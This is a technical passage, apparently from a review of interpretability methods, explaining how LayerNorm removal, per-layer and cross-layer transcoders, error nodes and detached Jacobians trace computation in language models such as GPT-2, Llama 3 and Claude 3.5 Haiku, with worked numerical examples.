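An increase of 0.025 in loss means the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on a typical prediction. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate this increase. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130. Baroni and colleagues traced this to three of the 10,000 samples, which contained tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

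Later work obtained similar results with other methods. Kanavalau and colleagues gradually removed all of GPT-2 Small's LayerNorms at the same time, except the final one, and reached a loss of 3.058. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a loss increase of 0.0087 for a model of GPT-2's scale with a different attention function, although the comparison model had not received the extra training.

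The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. GPT-2's last feed-forward layer has a few "confidence neurons" with large output weights that shift all logits by nearly the same amount. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but these neurons can still flatten the distribution by lengthening the final vector, which raises the normalisation scale. An analysis that freezes the scale would therefore miss nearly all of their effect. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium rose, while the version without LayerNorm was unaffected.

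Direct logit attribution shows how large the error from freezing a single scale can be. It estimates a component's direct effect on a logit by multiplying the component's output by the output matrix, using the recorded final scale. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the effect measured by subtracting each attention head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the version without LayerNorm, the error was exactly zero because the remaining operations were linear.

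Some of that 49% may not affect predictions. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before measuring anything, because adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities. Baroni and colleagues' formulas don't include this step, so their measured error may include a uniform shift in the logits.

Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused many of the method's errors, because the gradient through it vanishes in the direction of the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must work out which of two people receives something. At the layers they compared, removing LayerNorm lowered accuracy by 0.026 on average, with a standard deviation of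 0.082.

Only the final normalisation lies between a head's output and its direct effect on the logits, so holding its scale fixed removes the whole error. A patched residual stream also passes through all the later attention and feed-forward layers, which remain nonlinear even when the normalisation scales are fixed.

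## Cutting gradients at the feed-forward output

Once the attention weights and normalisation scales are held constant, the feed-forward layers are the only nonlinear part of a transformer left. Attribution graphs first detach each feed-forward layer's whole output, which makes the remaining computation linear but discards all influence that passes through the layer. They then restore that influence as a set of learned features, so how much the graph explains depends on how good those features are.

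### What the cut removes

In the notation of the layer equations, detaching the output gives

$$x^{\ell+1}_t = \tilde{x}^{\ell}_t + \mathrm{sg}\Big(\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(\tilde{x}^{\ell}_t)\big)\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial x^{\ell+1}_t}{\partial \tilde{x}^{\ell}_t} = I$$

A later position can then respond to an earlier one only through residual connections and the OV circuits of attention heads.

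Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completes with "basketball". Their graph has a path from features for Michael Jordan through features for basketball to the answer. With the cut alone, anything a feed-forward layer wrote about basketball would be a constant, with no link to the name that led to it.

A layer with a single number in its residual stream shows the loss and the repair. Let

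$$y = x + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

At $x = 2$, the feed-forward part contributes 3, so $y$ is 5, and the slope of $y$ is 4. Detaching that part turns the function into $x + 3$, which is still 5 at $x = 2$ but has a slope of 1.

Now describe the feed-forward part as a feature with activation $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and a decoder of 3. At $x = 2$ the activation is 1, and the output divides into 2 from the residual stream and 3 from the feature. The feature also responds to $x$. Raising $x$ by 0.1 raises $a$ by 0.1 and $y$ by 0.3, on top of the 0.1 that arrives directly. Adding the two paths gives $1 + 3 \times 1 = 4$, the true slope. (Leaving the original layer attached as well would count its path twice and give 7.)

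| $x$ | True $y$ | Output detached, no feature | With the path through the active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1 |

The path through the feature is exact until $x$ falls below 1. Below that point, the ReLU switches off and the true slope drops to 1, but the path still has a slope of 4.

### Transcoders as a bridge

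In this example the feature was obvious from the formula. A real feed-forward layer has thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a transcoder to find more useful units. Dunefsky and colleagues define one as a wide network with a single hidden layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

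Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term makes the transcoder imitate the layer, and the second keeps most features at zero on any one token. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when feature $i$ activates. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature writes to the output.

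The sparse autoencoder, a closely related network, learns to reproduce its own input from a few active features. It describes what a vector contains, but not how a feed-forward layer turned one vector into another. To connect an autoencoder feature before the layer with one after it, a researcher has to differentiate through the original neurons, and the answer changes with the prompt. A transcoder replaces that nonlinear step. Apart from the normalisation constant, the contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer at the same position is

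$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the trained weights, so one can compute it once and use it to find what generally activates feature $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for whole vocabularies by multiplying an encoder vector by every token embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

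To check whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features, researchers examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The samples are too small to show a difference, but they give no sign that transcoders' linear connections come with less interpretable features.

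Ge and colleagues explained that a ReLU inside a transcoder is acceptable, unlike the nonlinearity inside the original layer, because the transcoder's hidden units are sparse and can serve as the nodes of the graph. The nonlinearity is then inside a node, and every edge between nodes is linear. Effects are guaranteed to be linear only over one step, since an effect over several steps passes through ReLUs that may switch on or off.

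They also proved that the activation of a target node equals the sum of the contributions from all the nodes that have no inputs. Contributions can be negative, so a single one can exceed the total. In text with nested square brackets, a feature for the opening bracket supplied 104% of the activation of an "inside square brackets" feature within the outer pair. On a token just after an inner pair closed, it supplied 314%, and a closing-bracket feature accounted for most of the suppression.

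Ge and colleagues reduced the graph to a readable size by stopping the gradient at weak nodes during the backward pass. Upstream nodes therefore receive no credit for influence that travels through nodes left out of the final graph. On 20 prompts that asked GPT-2 Small to choose between two names, this method recovered more of the correct logit than removing weak nodes afterwards.

### Cross-layer transcoders

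Dunefsky and Ge trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained one system for the whole model, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For a single position, its equations are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\tilde{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

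where $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the true feed-forward output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if the input exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model, a dictionary of 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Larger dictionaries had lower errors for both models.

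Errors of this size accumulate when all the layers depend on reconstructions. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every feed-forward output in the 18-layer model with its reconstruction and let attention respond normally. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The prompts were harder than average, since they included only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

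### Error nodes

The local replacement model removes this mismatch on one prompt by adding back what the transcoder missed:

$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + \epsilon^{\ell}$$

The error $\epsilon^{\ell}$ is a constant vector, calculated once for each layer and position, and appears in the graph as an error node. With attention weights and normalisation scales also frozen, every activation and logit now equals its original value.

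*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so it is not evidence that the features are good. In the one-dimensional example, suppose training had produced a decoder of 2.5 instead of 3. At $x = 2$, the feature contributes 2.5, the error node 0.5 and the residual stream 2, so the total is still exactly 5, but the slope is 3.5 instead of 4. A transcoder with no working features would also give a total of 5, with an error of 3 and a slope of 1, which is the slope left by the cut alone.

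### Linear preactivations and nonlinear activations

A feature's preactivation is the number its encoder computes before JumpReLU acts on it. The encoder takes a dot product with the residual stream, which is a sum of token embeddings, earlier features' outputs, error vectors and constant biases, some of which arrived through frozen attention heads. The preactivation is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier node, and these terms are the edges of the attribution graph.

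If the feature is active, JumpReLU leaves the preactivation unchanged, so the edges also add up to the activation. The edges stop predicting the activation when a change moves the preactivation across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the preactivation is 0.6. Removing an input that contributes 0.2 lowers the preactivation to 0.4, but the activation falls from 0.6 to 0 because the feature switches off.

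The linearity of preactivations also limits what a feature can compute in one step. Ameisen and colleagues considered a hypothetical feature that detects sums equal to 5 by reading the two numbers directly. The preactivations for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, since each pair of sums uses the same numbers in the same places. If the first two are positive, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum. (The argument takes the threshold to be zero.)

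The addition graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku avoid the problem with an intermediate step. For 36+59, "lookup table" features respond to particular combinations, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, and activate features for sums ending in 5. The nonlinearity between the two steps allows a computation that a single linear sum cannot perform.

### Comparing neurons, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

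A graph could also use the model's own neurons as nodes. Apart from a bias, a feed-forward layer's output is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times the vector it writes, so using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no error. But very many neurons are active on each token, and single neurons are often hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore set weakly active neurons to zero for their comparison, which reintroduces error. Cross-layer transcoders did best on their measures, followed by per-layer transcoders, with the thresholded neurons well behind both.

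They used two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to one. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Replacement, the stricter score, is the share of influence on the output that originates at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes.

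For one example prompt about contacting the US patent office by telephone, the scores were:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries leave about the same share of each node's input unexplained, but how much influence can be traced to the prompt with each differs greatly. Path length is a likely reason. If errors supplied 20% of the input at every node, a two-step path would keep 64% of the influence and a four-step path 41%. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from tokens to output was 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer graph included a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

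Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Small with 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

The same group also found that better reconstruction does not always give a more traceable graph. Adding a direct linear path from input to output in each per-layer transcoder reduced the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but did not significantly improve the replacement scores on GPT-2 Small. They suspect that the linear path also carries forward errors from earlier layers. In a second experiment, they trained a set of transcoders further to make the full replacement model's predictions match the original's. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell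 from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

*CLT-Forge* later reported higher scores, with replacement of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although the transcoders explain only 70 to 80% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs. The models and prompts differ from those of Ameisen and colleagues, so the higher scores do not show that the dictionaries are better. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines replacement and completeness differently, crediting only the features a researcher has sorted into groups.

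Cross-layer transcoders also take more compute to train, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer, which multiplies the decoder parameters by about half the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. *CLT-Forge* made training feasible for smaller groups, with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B taking 17 hours on eight H100s. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders were as good as per-layer ones or better, depending on the measure.

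### Influence that the graph cannot trace

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The missing part of a feed-forward output depends on the prompt, but the graph treats it as a constant, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. Ameisen and colleagues found an extreme case when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request in scrambled letters for malware, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them.

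A transcoder will probably do badly on unusual text, because its training data contains little of it. Yet this is the text that someone studying an attack on a model most needs explained. The problem also affects other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are often too common for them to trace the important circuits.

Inactive features cause a different kind of gap, because the graph leaves out any feature at zero, which contributes nothing to later sums. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, for instance, computes effects only for features with non-zero activations. But a feature may be at zero because something suppressed it, and that suppression may have determined the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "can't answer" features are off when the model recognises the person in a question, so a graph for a question about Michael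 Jordan does not show them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which activated them, and could then add them to the graph by hand. This works if one already suspects that something is missing, but each prompt has tens of millions of inactive features, and there is no obvious way to search for the few that matter.

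### Correct outputs through a different mechanism

A transcoder can also misrepresent the layer even when it has no error. Suppose the training data for the one-dimensional example contained only $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. A feature with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x/2)$ and a decoder of 3 matches the true feed-forward part at both points, where it contributes 0 and 3. The error node is therefore zero at both points and doesn't reveal that the feature's slope at $x = 2$ is 1.5 instead of 3, or that the feature switches off at 0 instead of 1.

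Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to go wrong, because an early feature can write a later layer's result directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates it on a small network whose workings are known. A longer account on the forum LessWrong gives the details. The network receives four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

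$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. The researchers set these weights by hand and then trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs.

Both kinds of transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer version never activated a feature in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly from the inputs. A graph built from this cross-layer transcoder would omit the second step but still have perfect completeness and replacement scores, because there would be no errors.

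The training objective favours this shortcut. For each feature, the sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues grows with the feature's activation times the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. If the penalty is proportional to this product, and every activation and decoder norm is 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of 1. Giving it a second decoder raises the total penalty to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while activating a separate feature in the later layer raises it to 2.

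Language models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas matched per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers when the features were cross-layer, but the contribution was spread evenly over the layers when they were per-layer.

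This evidence is indirect. A cross-layer transcoder that correctly merges a chain of amplifying features, as in the Copenhagen example, would also shift activity to early layers. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so we cannot use the counts to tell useful merging from skipped steps. The counts still weaken the case for choosing a dictionary by its replacement score, because merging features and skipping steps both raise the score by shortening paths.

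One reader of the LessWrong account objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Training covered all 16 of the toy network's inputs, so there are no new ones to test. But the transcoder still leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention. In its version of the network, nothing travels along the connection between the two layers, so cutting that connection should make no difference. When the researchers cut it in the original network, the network could no longer compute the answer.

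## Freezing the gate inside a feed-forward layer

A researcher can also pass gradients through a feed-forward layer without training a transcoder, by freezing only the nonlinear factor in its activation function. This method uses the model's own weights, so it avoids inaccurate learned features and error nodes. The resulting linear map reproduces the layer's output exactly, but it often mispredicts how that output changes with the input. In gated layers, each input's contribution also depends on which factor the researcher freezes.

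### Activations as an input times a gate

Many activation functions have the form $f(x) = x\,g(x)$, where the gate $g(x)$ is a number that depends on $x$. The product rule gives the true slope, and detaching the gate removes its second term:

$$f'(x) = g(x) + x\,g'(x), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big[x\,\mathrm{sg}(g(x))\Big] = g(x)$$

For Swish, the gate is the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. (Some versions multiply $x$ by a constant inside the sigmoid.) For GELU, the gate is $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Gemma 3 uses an approximation to it:

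$$\Phi(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715\,x^3)\big]\Big)$$

A ReLU needs no stop-gradient, because its gate is constant on either side of zero and $g'(x)$ is already zero there.

| Activation | Output at $x = 2$ | Frozen slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Swish | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 |
| GELU | 1.954 | 0.977 | 1.085 |

SwiGLU, the gated layer in Llama 3, needs more care. Its two linear maps are $W$ and $Z$, its output matrix is $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry:

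$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\big[\mathrm{Swish}(Wx) \odot Zx\big]$$

Swish contains its own product, so each entry in the brackets has three factors that depend on $x$: the sigmoid, $Wx$ and $Zx$. Detaching only the sigmoid would leave a product of two linear maps, and the derivative times the input would be twice the output. The standard choice is to detach all of $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ and leave $Zx$ live:

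```python
gate = F.silu(x @ W.T)             # silu is PyTorch's name for Swish
h = gate.detach() * (x @ Z.T)      # same h, gradient through Z only
```

The Jacobian of the layer is then

$$W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)\big)\,Z$$

This matrix captures how the input passes through the layer's gates, but not how the input sets them. If a direction in the residual stream changes the output of $W$ but not of $Z$, the frozen Jacobian gives that direction no influence on the layer's output, even when it determines whether a unit is open or shut. Freezing attention weights similarly omits the influence of a token that only affects where a head attends.

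### Why biases matter

The practice of writing a nonlinear operation as an input-dependent matrix times the input was common in image denoising before anyone applied it to language models. *The Little Engine that Could* (2016) treats a denoiser as an algorithm with two phases. The first makes nonlinear decisions about the noisy image, and the second uses those decisions to build a linear filter and applies it to the same image. The paper also connects this filter to the Jacobian through Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Suppose that multiplying the input by any positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant:

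$$f(cx) = c\,f(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives $J(x)\,x = f(x)$, where $J$ is the ordinary Jacobian. For such a function, reconstruction requires no stop-gradients.

A ReLU network without biases has this property, because multiplying its input by a positive constant doesn't change which units are on. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, wrote the output of a ReLU denoiser for an image $y$ as

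$$f(y) = A_y\,y + b_y$$

where $A_y$ is the Jacobian and $b_y$ is the combined effect of all the biases. Without biases, $b_y$ is zero and the Jacobian alone reproduces the output.

Mohan and colleagues removed the biases because denoisers trained on a narrow range of noise levels failed outside it, where $b_y$ grew very rapidly. A bias-free network trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, for pixel values from 0 to 255, still worked well at a standard deviation of 90.

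In the one-dimensional layer from the previous section, $y = x + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the bias breaks the reconstruction. At $x = 2$ the slope is 4, so the slope times the input is 8, but the output is 5. The missing $-3$ is the bias of $-1$ inside the ReLU times the 3 outside it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) treats each bias as an extra input and proves in general that a ReLU network's output equals the input times its gradient plus the sum of each bias times its gradient.

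A transformer with biases can therefore still have an exact linear account, but part of its output comes from constants instead of tokens. Biases on the path that gradients still flow through, such as those in the value matrix or the output matrix, contribute to this constant part. A bias in a query, a key or the gate of a SwiGLU layer does not, because it affects only a quantity that the stop-gradient holds constant. GPT-2 has biases throughout, while Llama 3 and many other recent open-weight models have none in their linear layers.

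Removing biases is not enough if other operations break the scaling rule. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026), a single operation such as a LayerNorm raised a measure of the violation by four orders of magnitude, to about 0.9. A transformer has a normalisation step before every attention and feed-forward layer. Golden points out that Mohan and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem with batch normalisation and solved it by detaching the variance.

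### The detached Jacobian

Golden extended the method to whole language models in the 2025 paper that gave the Marin bridge example. He later retitled it *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. He freezes the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the activation gates together, and calls the result the detached Jacobian. Each layer is then a fixed linear map, and a sequence of linear maps without biases is also linear. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token, then

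$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}\,x_i$$

with one frozen Jacobian $J_i^{+}$ for each input token. Every $J_i^{+}$ depends on the whole prompt, because the other tokens help to set the attention weights and, through them, the scales and gates.

The equation is exact apart from rounding, and the errors Golden measured are what rounding would produce. The first version of the paper gave results in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and the later version added 64-bit.

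| Arithmetic | Gap between 1 and the next number | Relative error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $1 \times 10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-3}$ |
| 32-bit | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-6}$ |
| 64-bit | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | below $10^{-13}$ |

More precise arithmetic would not have reduced an error in the method itself. The later version reports reconstructions for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the largest of which is Qwen 3 14B. It also covers Phi 4 Mini, Ministral 8B, OLMo 2 7B and a Qwen 3 model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

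Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. For longer prompts, Golden computed only the top singular vectors of each matrix, reaching 100 tokens with the top 16 and just over 400 tokens with the top one.

A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads one input direction and writes one output direction, with a strength $S_k$ called its singular value. Golden found that a few parts dominate, and measured this with the stable rank:

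$$R = \frac{\sum_k S_k^2}{S_{\max}^2}$$

Stable rank is 1 for a matrix with a single part and 3,072 for one with 3,072 equally strong parts. Over 100 short phrases, the matrices at the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At later tokens, Qwen's matrices had higher stable ranks than Llama's.

Many of the dominant directions correspond to recognisable tokens. Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". For this prompt, the output directions included "most" and "first", and the input directions included "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens unrelated to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the same analysis of intermediate layers found nothing intelligible in the early layers, but by layer 25 it found directions related to bridges, highways and exits.

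The accuracy of the reconstruction is not evidence for these directions. For a one-token prompt, consider the matrix

$$\frac{y\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ also returns $y$ exactly when multiplied by $x$. It has a stable rank of 1, its output direction is the model's prediction, and its input direction is the token's embedding, but it contains no information about how the model got from one to the other. In Llama 3.2 3B, the reconstruction test checks 3,072 output numbers per token, while the matrix for each token has 9.4 million entries, so the test leaves nearly all of them undetermined. There is more reason to think Golden's matrices describe the model, because he builds them from its weights and recorded activations. But the low rank and the readable directions need support from some other test.

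### Reconstruction and sensitivity

Freezing the gate of a Swish unit preserves its output at the current input but can mispredict how that output changes. At $x = 2$, the output is 1.762 with or without freezing, but the frozen slope is 0.881 and the true slope is 1.091.

| Change in $x$ | Exact change in output | Frozen slope predicts | True slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 2.1 | +0.109 | +0.088 | +0.109 |
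| From 2 to 1 | −1.031 | −0.881 | −1.091 |
| From 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −1.762 | −2.182 |

For the small step, the true slope predicts the change correctly to three decimal places, and the frozen slope's prediction is about a fifth too low. For complete removal, the frozen slope predicts the change exactly, and the true slope overshoots it by 0.42.

The frozen slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point $(2, 1.762)$. Swish passes through both points, so this line gives the exact change in output when the input moves between $0$ and $2$. The true slope is the slope of the tangent at $x = 2$, which follows the curve closely near that point and less closely further away.

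The frozen slope can also have the wrong sign. Swish's true slope is negative below its minimum near $x = -1.28$, while the frozen slope is always positive. At $x = -2$ the frozen slope is 0.119 and the true slope is −0.091, so a small increase in the input lowers the output instead of raising it as the approximation implies.

Freezing the gate gives the exact effect of removing a unit's whole input, but this has limited use because researchers rarely remove all of it. In a language model, that input is a sum of contributions from many tokens and earlier components, and researchers usually want to know what happens without one of them. Suppose the input of 2 is the sum of two contributions, 5 and −3.

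| Contribution removed | New $x$ | Exact change | Frozen slope predicts | True slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | −1.90 | −4.40 | −5.45 |
| −3 | 5 | +3.20 | +2.64 | +3.27 |

Removing either term leaves $x$ nonzero, so the line from the origin no longer gives the correct output. The frozen slope predicts more than twice the real effect of removing the 5. For removing the −3, the true slope is more accurate than the frozen one.

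No other slope would solve this. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, a nonlinear function of a sum is not the sum of the function's values at each term. If the input of 2 consists of two contributions of 1, removing either lowers the output by 1.031. The two effects add up to 2.061, more than the whole output of 1.762. Contributions that sum to the output therefore cannot all equal the effects of removing each one.

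Kobayashi and colleagues divide the output with integrated gradients, a method that averages the true slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. They use a baseline of zero. For contributions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ with sum $s$, the share of $c_j$ is

$$c_j \int_0^1 f'(\alpha s)\,d\alpha = c_j\,\frac{f(s) - f(0)}{s}$$

Since $f(0) = 0$ for Swish and GELU, this equals $c_j\,g(s)$, which is the share that gate freezing assigns. The frozen slope is therefore the average of the true slopes between zero and the current input. This justifies the shares without relying on stop-gradients, provided zero is a sensible baseline.

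These shares can capture effects that attention weights alone do not, because the vector a feed-forward layer receives already mixes information from several tokens, and the layer can strengthen some of it and weaken the rest. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the ranking of token contributions before and after each feed-forward network and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. The average over layers was 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.21 for BERT-base. The networks often amplified links between parts of a word or phrase, such as "stud" and "ies" or "soap" and "opera". The surrounding residual connections and normalisation then partly cancelled these effects.

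Golden states that his reconstruction holds only at the input where he computed the matrices, because softmax weights, scales and smooth gates all vary continuously. In a bias-free ReLU network, by contrast, one Jacobian serves a whole region of inputs. He writes that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance away, but he considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens. This reasonably addresses concerns about tiny changes to an embedding. However, replacing one token with another is a much larger change, and the matrices for the original prompt aren't guaranteed to be accurate there either.

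Golden applied one prompt's matrix to another prompt in a pilot experiment on steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen subject. He computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by it, and blended the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in sentences about Arizona and New York.

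In a 2026 comment on LessWrong, Golden attributes the success of steering to the operators being "exact and not approximations". But the matrix is exact only for the prompt about the Golden Gate, and steering applies it to different embeddings. Low rank may be a simpler explanation. If one component dominates a matrix, its output points in nearly the same direction for any input, so multiplying by it would be much like adding a fixed "bridge" vector, which is already a common way to steer models. The three published examples do not compare the two methods.

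The comment replied to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which discusses the ordinary Jacobian. The review interprets that matrix as what the model would become more likely to say if it thought about a concept "an infinitesimal amount more", which is a measure of sensitivity. Golden's matrix divides up what the model has already computed. The Swish unit shows that the two quantities can differ in size and even in sign.

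### Dividing up a product

There is no unique way to split a product between its two factors. If $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor's ordinary gradient by its value gives $3 \times 2$ for $u$ and $2 \times 3$ for $v$, or 12 in total. As with $x \cdot x$, this counts the product once for each factor.

The double counting disappears if the researcher freezes one factor or gives each factor half:

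| Treatment | Share of $u$ | Share of $v$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Freeze $u$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze $v$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half to each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The half-share rule is also easy to implement with a stop-gradient on half of the result instead of on one factor. Some forms of relevance propagation, an older family of attribution methods, use this rule.

```python
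y = u * v
y = 0.5 * y + 0.5 * y.detach()     # same value, half the gradient
```

The ordinary gradient's shares of 6 correctly measure the effect of removing one factor, since setting either to zero lowers the product by 6. They are wrong only as parts of a total, because both shares count the same 6 units and so add up to 12. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give 3 to each factor, which matches the half-share rule.

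The choice matters more when both factors depend on the same tokens, as they do in a gated layer. Let two tokens contribute $p = 1$ and $q = 1$, with $u = 2p$ and $v = p + 2q$, so the factors are again 2 and 3.

| Treatment | Share of $p$ | Share of $q$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeze $u$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Freeze $v$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half to each | 4 | 2 | 6 |
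| Exact loss on removal | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Freezing $u$ attributes twice as much influence to token $q$ as to $p$, while the half-share rule ranks $p$ above $q$. Freezing $v$ attributes no influence to $q$, even though removing $q$ would reduce the output by two-thirds.

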